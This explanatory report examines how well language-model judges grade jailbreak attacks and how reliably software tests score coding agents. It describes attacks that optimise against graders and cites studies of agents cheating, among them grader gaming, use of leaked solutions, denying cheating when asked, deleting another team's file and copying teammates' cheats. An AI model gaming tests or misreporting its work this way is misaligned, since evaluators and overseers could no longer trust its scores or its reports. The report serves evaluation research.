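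Wan and colleagues do not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each source, and it can be hard to tell a difference in definition from an error. The HarmBench classifier's instructions require an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, so when it rejects a weak piece of fake news, it may be applying that standard correctly or misclassifying the text. In the garak results, the missing backslash was an error, but no grader matched the reference more than 63% of the time in the Topic category. Erez and colleagues suggest that such low accuracy across graders may mean the attack's definition of success is unclear.

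### Compliance or harmful consequence

Much of the disagreement about definitions is over whether an attack succeeds when the model does what the attacker asked or when the output could cause harm. The pizza-powered Tesla and a confident set of hacking instructions that would not work are both successes by the first standard and failures by the second.

Compliance is usually easier to grade than harmful consequence, since the grader only has to compare the response with the request. It is also a reasonable measure of whether a model's safety training holds, because a model that gives unworkable instructions today might give working ones after an upgrade. But grading compliance inflates the attack success rate (ASR) with responses that no attacker could use. Harmful consequence is closer to what most people mean by danger, but it is much harder to judge because someone has to know whether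 the instructions work.

Wan and colleagues used different standards for their human labels depending on how serious the request was. For serious requests, such as weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the model agreed and provided steps towards the goal, even if the steps did not fully work. For less serious ones, such as fake news or insults, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. If a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce, the attack counted as failed because the model had not carried out the request.

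This is a sensible compromise, but another team could justify a different one, and the choice affects which grader looks best. The yes-or-no judge with criteria came closest to the human labels. Its instructions exclude vague and harmless answers, much like the labeller's own rule, so it may have done best partly because the two definitions were similar and partly because it assessed the answers more accurately. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Llama Guard 3, because the team left the list of hazards out of its prompt.

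A written criterion does not settle every case either. One person assigned the labels, and Wan and colleagues found that the verdicts depended on what that person could verify. Someone with programming experience can tell whether malicious code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country as plausible.

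## How accurate are language-model judges on the outputs of attacks?

In published checks, automated graders' agreement with human labels ranges from nearly perfect to roughly 50%, sometimes for the same grader. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of responses in one check and on 45% in part of another. Much of the gap seems to come from which responses the researchers asked people to label.

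### The early checks

The HarmBench classifier is a language model trained to decide whether a response carries out a particular harmful request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found that many older classifiers failed on simple but unusual cases, such as a response that refuses at first and then complies, or harmful text that answers a different request. The HarmBench classifier's validation set has 596 responses from many models under many kinds of attack, each labeled by three people. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reran the classifier on this set and found that it agreed with the majority label 90% of the time. It caught 97% of the harmful responses, but Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

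*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a grader designed to account for "empty" jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safety training, and an empty one produces a response that doesn't refuse but contains little of use. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. One version is a language-model judge with a written rubric, and the other is a smaller model trained for the task. Both versions gave scores close to the human scores for every attack method in the study.

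*A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Inan and colleagues introduced in 2023, as an example of very high agreement with people on a fixed test set. It argues that such checks do not account for how attacks change a model's output. That criticism is less convincing for HarmBench and StrongREJECT, because their checks included attack outputs.

### A result near chance

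For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, the team drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. It used five methods:

- direct prompting, which asks the plain question repeatedly
- GCG, the gibberish-string attack
- GCG-REINFORCE, which also uses a grader's score to guide the search for that string
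- PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewording the request
- Best-of-N, which repeats the request with small changes

People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The labels measure compliance, so malicious code counts as harmful even if it wouldn't run. The team labelled 2,370 responses itself and hired outside labellers for the other 4,272. It reviewed 90 of the outside assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

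The study compared these labels with the verdicts of the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. It calls all four "judges", but they are specialised safety graders rather than current general-purpose models working from written criteria.

The main test used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. Many results were close to that. On answers to plain questions, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

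Changing the cutoff for calling a response harmful didn't make the judges much more accurate. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

### Three proposed causes

The team attributes these failures to differences between the responses in its study and those that developers used to train and check the graders. Attacks can distort a model's output, sometimes into garbled text. Models also write in different styles, so a grader that works on one model's responses may misgrade another's. The smaller models' responses were slightly harder to grade. Some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are also harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

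Accuracy clearly depends on the kind of harm. It varied widely between requests, and the average rose to 70% when the team kept only the 41 of the 100 requests that were easiest to grade. The team offers these 41 as a more reliable benchmark. But it chose them using the graders' accuracy on the same data, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new responses. A benchmark of easy cases may also leave out the subtle harms that a company most needs to test.

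The choice of responses probably explains more than distortion by attacks does. Plain questions add no gibberish or disguise, yet the answers to them were among the hardest to grade for Llama 3.1 8B.

### What the filter did

People labelled only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT's trained model, had scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most attempts fail, especially with Best-of-N, so paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But the filter removed the easy refusals and kept StrongREJECT's false alarms, which other graders may also get wrong.

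Using one grader to choose which responses people label can distort the measured accuracy of another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a grader flags 90 of those and 45 of the harmless ones, so it is right 94.5% of the time. A second grader gives the same verdicts. If people label only the 135 flagged responses, and the team then balances the set with 45 harmful and 45 harmless ones, the second grader calls all 90 responses in the set harmful and scores 50%. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the first grader's, it would have scored about 92.5%.

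Safety graders could therefore score near chance on this test and still be highly accurate across all of an attack's outputs. The result is better evidence that they share many of StrongREJECT's mistakes. That is still a serious problem, because the attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from flagged responses, and a second grader of the same kind may be almost useless for checking them.

The set says little about missed harm. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT rejected, so it cannot show how many of those were harmful.

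The paper also seems to contain a significant misprint. It describes the set as "relatively balanced", with 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages are probably swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports elsewhere that the number of responses fell at each higher level of harm. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the total but not the split.

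The swap matters because the harmful share is also StrongREJECT's precision on these responses. A precision of 22% means that nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms. Even a grader with a 1% false positive rate would have precision this low if only about 0.3% of the responses were harmful, which could easily happen when an attack makes thousands of attempts.

A random sample can instead make a judge look more accurate than it is. *DoubtProbe* (2026) chose its judge by randomly sampling 50 responses from each type of attack and having three experts label them. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 98.3% of the time, the highest rate among the judges compared. But if 95% of attacks fail, a judge that always answers "failed" will agree with people 95% of the time without detecting any of the successful ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) criticises raw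 agreement because it doesn't correct for chance. A check of a judge needs to report the true and false positive rates separately.

### Attacks that exploit the grader

An attack can benefit from a grader's mistakes without anyone intending it. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts, which gives it many chances to produce failed attempts that the grader wrongly counts as successes.

GCG-REINFORCE can do so more directly, because its search favours changes that raise a grader's score. If the grader scores some kind of harmless text too highly, the search may move towards that text. Mazeika and colleagues warned in 2024 that several studies scored attacks on the same measure the attacks optimised. They recommended using a separate grader for the final score.

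PAIR has a similar weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists it among the methods that don't use a grader's feedback, but also describes it as refining its prompts with feedback from a safety judge. Microsoft's PyRIT also uses a grader's verdicts to decide when to continue an attack, so the risk extends beyond academic attacks.

The evidence that GCG-REINFORCE exploited graders is suggestive but weak. JailJudge was worst at separating harmful from harmless responses on this attack, at 48%, and best on ordinary GCG, at 64%. But an attack that was learning to fool a grader should raise that grader's scores, and neither the graders' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently as the attacks progressed. The lack of a consistent rise is hard to interpret because the comparison included only responses that had already scored above 0.5 with StrongREJECT. The team suggests that these attacks mainly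 stop a model from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful after that.

The case against Best-of-N is clearer. In one comparison, multiplying each attack's success rate by the grader's precision on that attack moved Best-of-N from first place to last. Suppose a grader flags Best-of-N as successful on 90% of goals with 20% precision, and another attack on 40% of goals with 60% precision. The corrected success rates are 18% and 24%, so the ranking reverses.

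This correction is reasonable if each attack stops at its first flagged response. It is too severe if an attack collects ten flagged responses for a goal, because at least one may well be real even if the grader's precision is low. The study found that this chance rises with the number of flagged responses, and recommends collecting several per goal. The reversal shows that a grader's mistakes can determine which attack looks best, but the corrected rates may not be accurate.

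### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time would be right about 97% of the time by majority vote if their mistakes were independent, but only 90% of the time if they all made the same mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement within its panel of four. If $p$ is the share of graders that call a response harmful, the agreement score is

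$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The agreement score is 1 when all four graders agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their average scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings.

One grader was right on only 17% of the responses that all the other graders had misjudged, and another on 30%, compared with an average of a little over half on the full set. If the graders' mistakes were independent, each would have done about as well on these responses as on any others.

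Some of these shared mistakes may be problems with the labels. When a person mislabels a response, every grader that judges it correctly appears wrong. The graders' definitions also differ from those of the labellers, who counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. But mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole pattern if about 95% of the labels were right.

The filter may also exaggerate the overlap, since it selects responses that one safety grader has flagged. A panel could do better on less selected responses, although in the garak experiment a majority vote of three judges was slightly less accurate than the best judge alone. Agreement within a panel can help identify ambiguous cases, but it does not replace human labels.

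### Judges with explicit criteria

The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tended to flag too much, but small general-purpose models used as judges can flag too little. Gao asked three of these models a short yes-or-no question about each of HarmBench's 596 responses, about 45% of which humans had labeled harmful. The reported ASRs in this table are derived from Gao's figures.

| Grader | True positive rate | Precision | Reported ASR |
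|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A judge can have high precision and still miss nearly all the harmful outputs. Gao did not tune the prompt, so better instructions might have helped.

Newer small models are also erratic when the question is this simple. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) used models with 8 to 12 billion parameters as judges. It reran each attack for each judge, so the choice of judge could affect the attack as well as the grading. The reported attack success rate for one version of the GCG attack was 6% with Qwen 3.5 as the judge and 88% with Gemma 4.

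The revised judge answers a series of narrower questions instead of a single one. It first sees only the response and writes the request that the response would answer. If the response has no substance, the attack counts as failed. Otherwise, the judge writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. It compares its reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the judge picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

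This method narrowed the range of attack success rates for the same attack to 36–48%. It almost never counted a refusal as a success, but it missed many real successes, especially when a response was too incomplete to reveal the request. Its results are more consistent across judges but tend to understate the attack success rate.

A larger judge with detailed criteria can do much better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five used the same judge, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 modified not to refuse to read harmful material. The most accurate grader was JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It was right on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT's written rubric reached 89.5% and 93.0%.

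The second set is useful to compare with the coin-flip study because it also excludes refusals. It contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight kinds of attack, and people judged 73 of them successful. A judge that called every attack a failure would score 78%, so the raw accuracies somewhat overstate how well the judges do. But Mu's figures imply that, on a balanced set with the same error rates, JADES would score about 94% and even JailbreakBench, a simpler judge prompt, would score about 82%. Both are far above chance, so graders can judge the outputs of attacks even without easy refusals.

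Mu attributes the results of the two best methods to their structure. That is plausible, but explicit criteria don't guarantee a good result, since JailbreakRadar also has three written criteria and did noticeably worse. It counts incomplete or fictionalised help, and even an expression of willingness, as success, so its lower agreement may reflect this looser definition. All the responses came from older models, and the team that created JADES also created the first of the two datasets.

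*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, checked a newer judge on responses from newer models. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response on three questions: whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how many harmful details it contained from a list written for that request. An attack counted as successful only if the response passed all three cutoffs. People also labelled 600 responses from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, including responses that the judge had rejected.

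The judge agreed with the labels on 89.0% of responses. It flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. The higher miss rate makes sense because the judge has three requirements, and it misses a harmful response that fails any one of them.

The agreement figure is slightly inflated. After the first comparison, reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict. This raised agreement from 86% to 89%. Nobody rechecked the other 516, so the review could credit the judge where the labeller had been wrong but could not catch responses that both had misjudged.

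The miss rate probably understates the share of real successes the judge would miss in many ordinary scans. For Grok and Gemini, the team deliberately sampled about as many rejected responses as flagged ones. People judged about 28% of the rejected responses and 97% of the flagged ones to be real successes. If those shares held in a scan that flagged only a quarter of its responses, the judge would miss nearly half of the real successes.

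The judge's misses also affect the leaderboard, which counts "universal" jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as chemistry. At the judge's true positive rate of 76%, a technique that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely qualify. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard's counts for vulnerable models are therefore probably too low. They found similar miss rates for Grok and Gemini, so the comparison between those two is less affected.

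People checked 100 random responses from each of the well-defended models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks. The judge flagged none of Claude's responses and two of GPT-5.5's. Both flags were false alarms, so the judge alone would have given GPT-5.5 an attack success rate of 2% on a sample with no successful attacks. With samples this small, the true rate for either model could still be a few percent.

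### Apologies and useless answers

The tone of a response can sway even a judge with sensible criteria. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic or wordy phrasing could distort their verdicts on which of two sources was safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an apology alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that the share of harmful responses missed by safety judges rose by up to 24 percentage points when only the style changed.

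Gao found that small judges often changed a correct verdict when a polite refusal was added to the start of an otherwise unchanged harmful answer. A target that habitually apologises before complying could therefore look safer than it is. The HarmBench classifier almost never made this error. Judges can also err outside safety tests, and for reasons other than small changes of tone. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), from RAND, tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none that was reliable throughout. Formatting, paraphrasing and extra length could all cause errors.

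A response can also sound dangerous without being useful. Panfilov and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models give deliberately wrong answers to harmful requests while appearing to comply, and that these answers fool safety classifiers. Other studies cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that many supposed jailbreaks contained invented or unusable instructions, and that judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge.

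Agreement with human labels may not reveal this problem, because people without the relevant expertise may be fooled too. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately ignored whether instructions would work. Timm and colleagues' labellers were experts in red-teaming rather than in chemistry or biology, and checked whether a technical answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, not whether it was correct. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, so accidental errors may become less common, but a model could still give a wrong answer deliberately.

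## What goes wrong when software tests do the grading?

A software test grades a coding agent's program by running it, so nothing the agent wrote about the program affects the result. Tests therefore avoid most of the weaknesses of language-model judges. But they can fail a program that works or pass one that doesn't, and some agents pass the tests without doing the task.

### How a coding benchmark grades an agent

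SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each one, the harness gives the agent a description of a fault and a copy of the project from before the fix. The harness then applies the agent's edit, called a patch, and runs both the tests that failed before and must now pass, and those that already passed and must keep passing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent sees neither set. If any test in either set fails, the problem counts as unsolved.

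Both the problems and the tests come from the projects' own history. A programmer fixed the fault and wrote tests for the fix, and a maintainer (someone who decides which changes a project accepts) approved it. The approved fix is the reference solution. Two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench, use the same method, but the agent's task is to add a feature. Collecting realistic tasks this way takes little effort. However, the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers that the agent can't read.

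The error formula for red-teaming also applies here, with a correct patch counting as a success. The score falls when tests reject correct patches and rises when they accept incorrect ones.

### When the reference solution fails

A reference solution should pass its own tests every time. A research group checked this on FeatBench, which has 156 tasks from 25 projects. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) reports that, over five runs, the reference solutions passed on an average of only 37.3% of the tasks.

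The problem was a broken test environment, not overly demanding tests. Some software packages were missing, some tasks ran out of memory, and some tests failed only when run at the same time as others. The group repaired these faults in stages and moved the benchmark to a different harness, Harbor.

| Version of FeatBench | Tasks | Reference solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 156 | 37.3% |
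| Original harness, partly repaired | 156 | 83.3% |
| Harbor | 156 | 95.2% |
| Harbor, without the remaining unreliable items | 155 | 99.8% |

In the last step, the group also dropped one task and about 0.2% of the individual tests. Dropping one task can explain at most 0.6 points of the final 4.6-point rise, so the dropped tests probably explain most of the rest. A few unreliable tests can affect many results when a single failed test fails a whole task.

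An average pass rate can also hide unstable verdicts. With the partly repaired harness, the reference solutions passed on 83% of tasks in a typical run, but the failing tasks varied between runs, and only 42% of tasks passed in all 20 runs. An agent that submitted identical patches twice could therefore get different scores.

These problems lowered the agents' scores. When the group ran GPT-5 on the original version, it scored 21.8%, although FeatBench's developers had reported 29.9%. With the partly repaired harness, it scored 41.0%. The clearest cause was a set of tasks from Conan, a tool for managing software libraries, which make up about a third of the benchmark. On the group's computers, these tasks failed every time, even with the reference solution, apparently because a program that prepares code for testing was misconfigured. The harness recorded these breakdowns as failures by the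 agent, just as it would for a bad patch.

The group found an even simpler case on SWE-bench. The scaffold it was using, OpenHands, copied the project to a second folder and had the agent work there, while the tests ran on the version in the first folder. The harness was testing the old, faulty code, so even a perfect agent would have scored zero. A zero is at least suspicious, which makes this error easier to notice than one that produces a believable score, such as 21.8% on a hard benchmark.

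Repairing or removing broken tasks is safer than dividing a model's score by the share of tasks on which the reference solutions pass. For GPT-5, the division gives 58% on the original benchmark, where the reference solutions pass on only 37.3% of tasks, but 49% on the partly repaired version (41.0% divided by 83.3%). Some of the difference may be chance, but the division would be right only if the broken tasks were as hard as the others. One project causes a third of the benchmark to fail, so the broken tasks are hardly a random sample.

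SWE-bench Verified is in much better condition, but the group's first run of the reference solutions still passed on only 90.8% of the problems. A fresh download of the official files raised this to 96.2%, and ten runs outside the group's corporate network averaged 98.6%. None of these runs involved an agent, yet the results differ by nearly eight points, more than the gap between many competing models.

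### Tests that accept only one right answer

Running the reference solution cannot reveal that a test is too strict, because the author wrote the test with that solution in mind. Suppose a task asks for a way to export a report, and the hidden test calls a function named `export_report`. An agent that names its function `save_report` fails, even if the function works perfectly. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found tests that required the exact class names in the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a single whitespace character can decide whether a solution passes.

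OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a search for such flaws in the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task, and 249 tasks, or 34.1%, were labelled as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

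Most of the flaws make the tests reject good work. Some tests enforce details that the instructions never mention, some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check, and others point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The remaining flaw lets incomplete solutions pass because the tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so these figures exclude any flaws in the other 445.

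OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models compete on this benchmark, but its findings agree fairly well with those of the independent audit. That audit covered the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's two reviews come to about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range, if tests that check too little are left out.

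OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro because of an earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports on 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%), and 35.5% of the 138 had tests that were too strict. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed.

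When a strong model fails a problem in SWE-bench Verified, the cause is often a flaw in the problem itself. As models improve, they solve most of the sound problems, so broken ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. A rise from 85% to 88% may then depend more on how a model copes with bad tests than on how well it programs.

A model can pass a strict test if it has memorized the original solution. The Centre for Software Excellence notes that OpenAI's earlier audit also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce reference solutions or details of the problems word for word. A model that has seen the project's later code during training is more likely to use the name that the hidden test expects. The same strict test can therefore have a higher true positive rate for one model than for another, which can distort rankings as well as scores.

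### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with the judgment of people who maintain the benchmark's software projects. Four maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

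Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so METR checked how often they would turn down good work by mixing in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

On average, the models' test scores were 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before this correction and 24 points higher after it. Those gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 23%, or 34% after the correction. Before the correction, maintainers would therefore have accepted about four in ten of the model-written patches that passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human-written ones.

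The correction matters a great deal, but it depends on a sample of only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error is narrower because it leaves out this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the correction is too small and the gap is overstated.

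Some rejected patches did not fix the fault or broke other code. If the maintainer was right, the tests should not have passed them. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Those flaws matter to a company that has to maintain the code for years, but not to one that only wants the fault fixed. The mix of problems varied by model. GPT-5's patches had many more quality problems than the Anthropic models' patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged that more of its passing patches did not fix the fault.

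METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least about 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores, this time uncorrected, were still 24 points below their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about the last details does not explain the whole gap.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the models. The study covers one benchmark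 and one scaffold, and all its models are now more than a year old.

The gap appeared to widen by about ten points a year as newer models came out, but METR calls this weak evidence. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to four points a year with a standard error of twelve, which is no evidence of a trend.

METR also checked for the opposite error, in which tests reject valid work. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which came from 27 problems, and found this error on only one problem. That result does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found overly strict tests in 35.5% of the problems it examined. Those 49 problems make up about 10% of the benchmark, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers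 looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed, many of which were probably bad anyway.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the test. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched records of its past evaluations for this behaviour. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluation implements it. They distinguish two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without achieving the task's purpose.

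| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Attempts that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known security flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

A tool based on a language model searched the transcripts, and people confirmed every case counted in the table. The tool may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher.

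The averages also hide large differences between models and between tasks. CAISI ran five models on 498 of the SWE-bench problems, and all five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a rate of 1% for that model. On CVE-Bench the cases clustered by task, with several models exploiting the same few of the 15 tasks. The SWE-bench pattern suggests a problem with the model, while the CVE-Bench pattern suggests a problem with the tasks, which is usually easier to fix. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. For example, every model tried to guess an answer on Cybench at least once, and none succeeded.

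The models CAISI tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a more recent study found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes the security company Dreadnode's tests of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with an individual audit of every transcript. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, but CAISI's figure is a share of all attempts, while Dreadnode's is a share of passes. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4% (41.5% minus 26.1%), about fifty times CAISI's.

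Newer, more capable models and a more thorough search may each explain part of the difference. A prompt with explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate at which models cheated from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on hacking tasks. It counts any out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action as cheating, whether or not the action works. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and says the models often failed to admit the cheating when questioned. Asking a model whether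 it cheated is therefore unreliable, and somebody has to examine the transcript.

The widest range of cheating rates comes from the security firm Gray Swan, which began publishing test results for current models on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The developer alone does not explain such differences, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

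Small differences in this ranking mean little. Each scenario variant ran five times, and Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A rate of 0.8% could come from a model that cheated in one of its five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These rates also don't show how much cheating inflates scores on an ordinary benchmark. Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary to finish a job. For example, an agent that had to free some storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, without necessarily fooling a grader. A benchmark about cheating also probably offers more opportunities to cheat than most test suites do. The results do show that the same loophole can raise two models' scores by very different amounts.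 If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks had the same weakness, Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably gain much more from it than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that counting how often agents cheat usually depends on human readers or judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants detectable shortcuts in the benchmark's tasks, so that software can record when an agent takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but it covers only the planted shortcuts.

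Cheating can spread among agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Evaluators can't treat results from such a group as independent, because one agent's discovery of a cheat may turn dozens of failures into passes.

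Inflated scores do not always come from cheating by the model. DebugML's *Agentic safety testing* describes a search of transcripts that found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. A model and its scaffold are scored together, so a scaffold that supplies answers raises the score even when the model does not cheat. The Centre for Software Excellence also cites a team at Berkeley that could get near-perfect scores on every major agent benchmark it audited without solving any tasks. The audit does not show how often this happens in practice, but it means that a high score alone does not prove any ability.

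### When opposite errors cancel

If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, but overly strict tests and crashes fail 12 of its correct solutions, it is left with 48 passes. Twelve of the 40 tasks it did not solve might also pass, eight because the tests check too little and four because the agent cheats. The harness would then report the correct solve rate of 60%, even though 24 of the 100 verdicts are wrong and a fifth of the passes are for unsolved tasks.

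These tests have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. The two kinds of error balance only when an agent's true success rate is 60%, so the same tests would underrate a stronger agent and overrate a weaker one.

Partial repairs can therefore make a score less accurate. Fixing only the crashes and the strict tests raises the agent's score to 72%, while only closing the loopholes and adding missing checks lowers it to 48%. Each repair improves the benchmark but moves the score 12 points away from the true 60%. The repair of FeatBench, for example, made sure that correct reference solutions pass, but that doesn't show whether the tests also accept bad patches. For that reason, the Centre for Software Excellence recommends also submitting an empty patch to every task, since an empty patch should never pass.

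SWE-bench Pro shows opposite errors. OpenAI reports that the best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were too broken to pass, no model could score much above 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the review by agents found only 531 sound tasks, and the engineers found only 482. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count.

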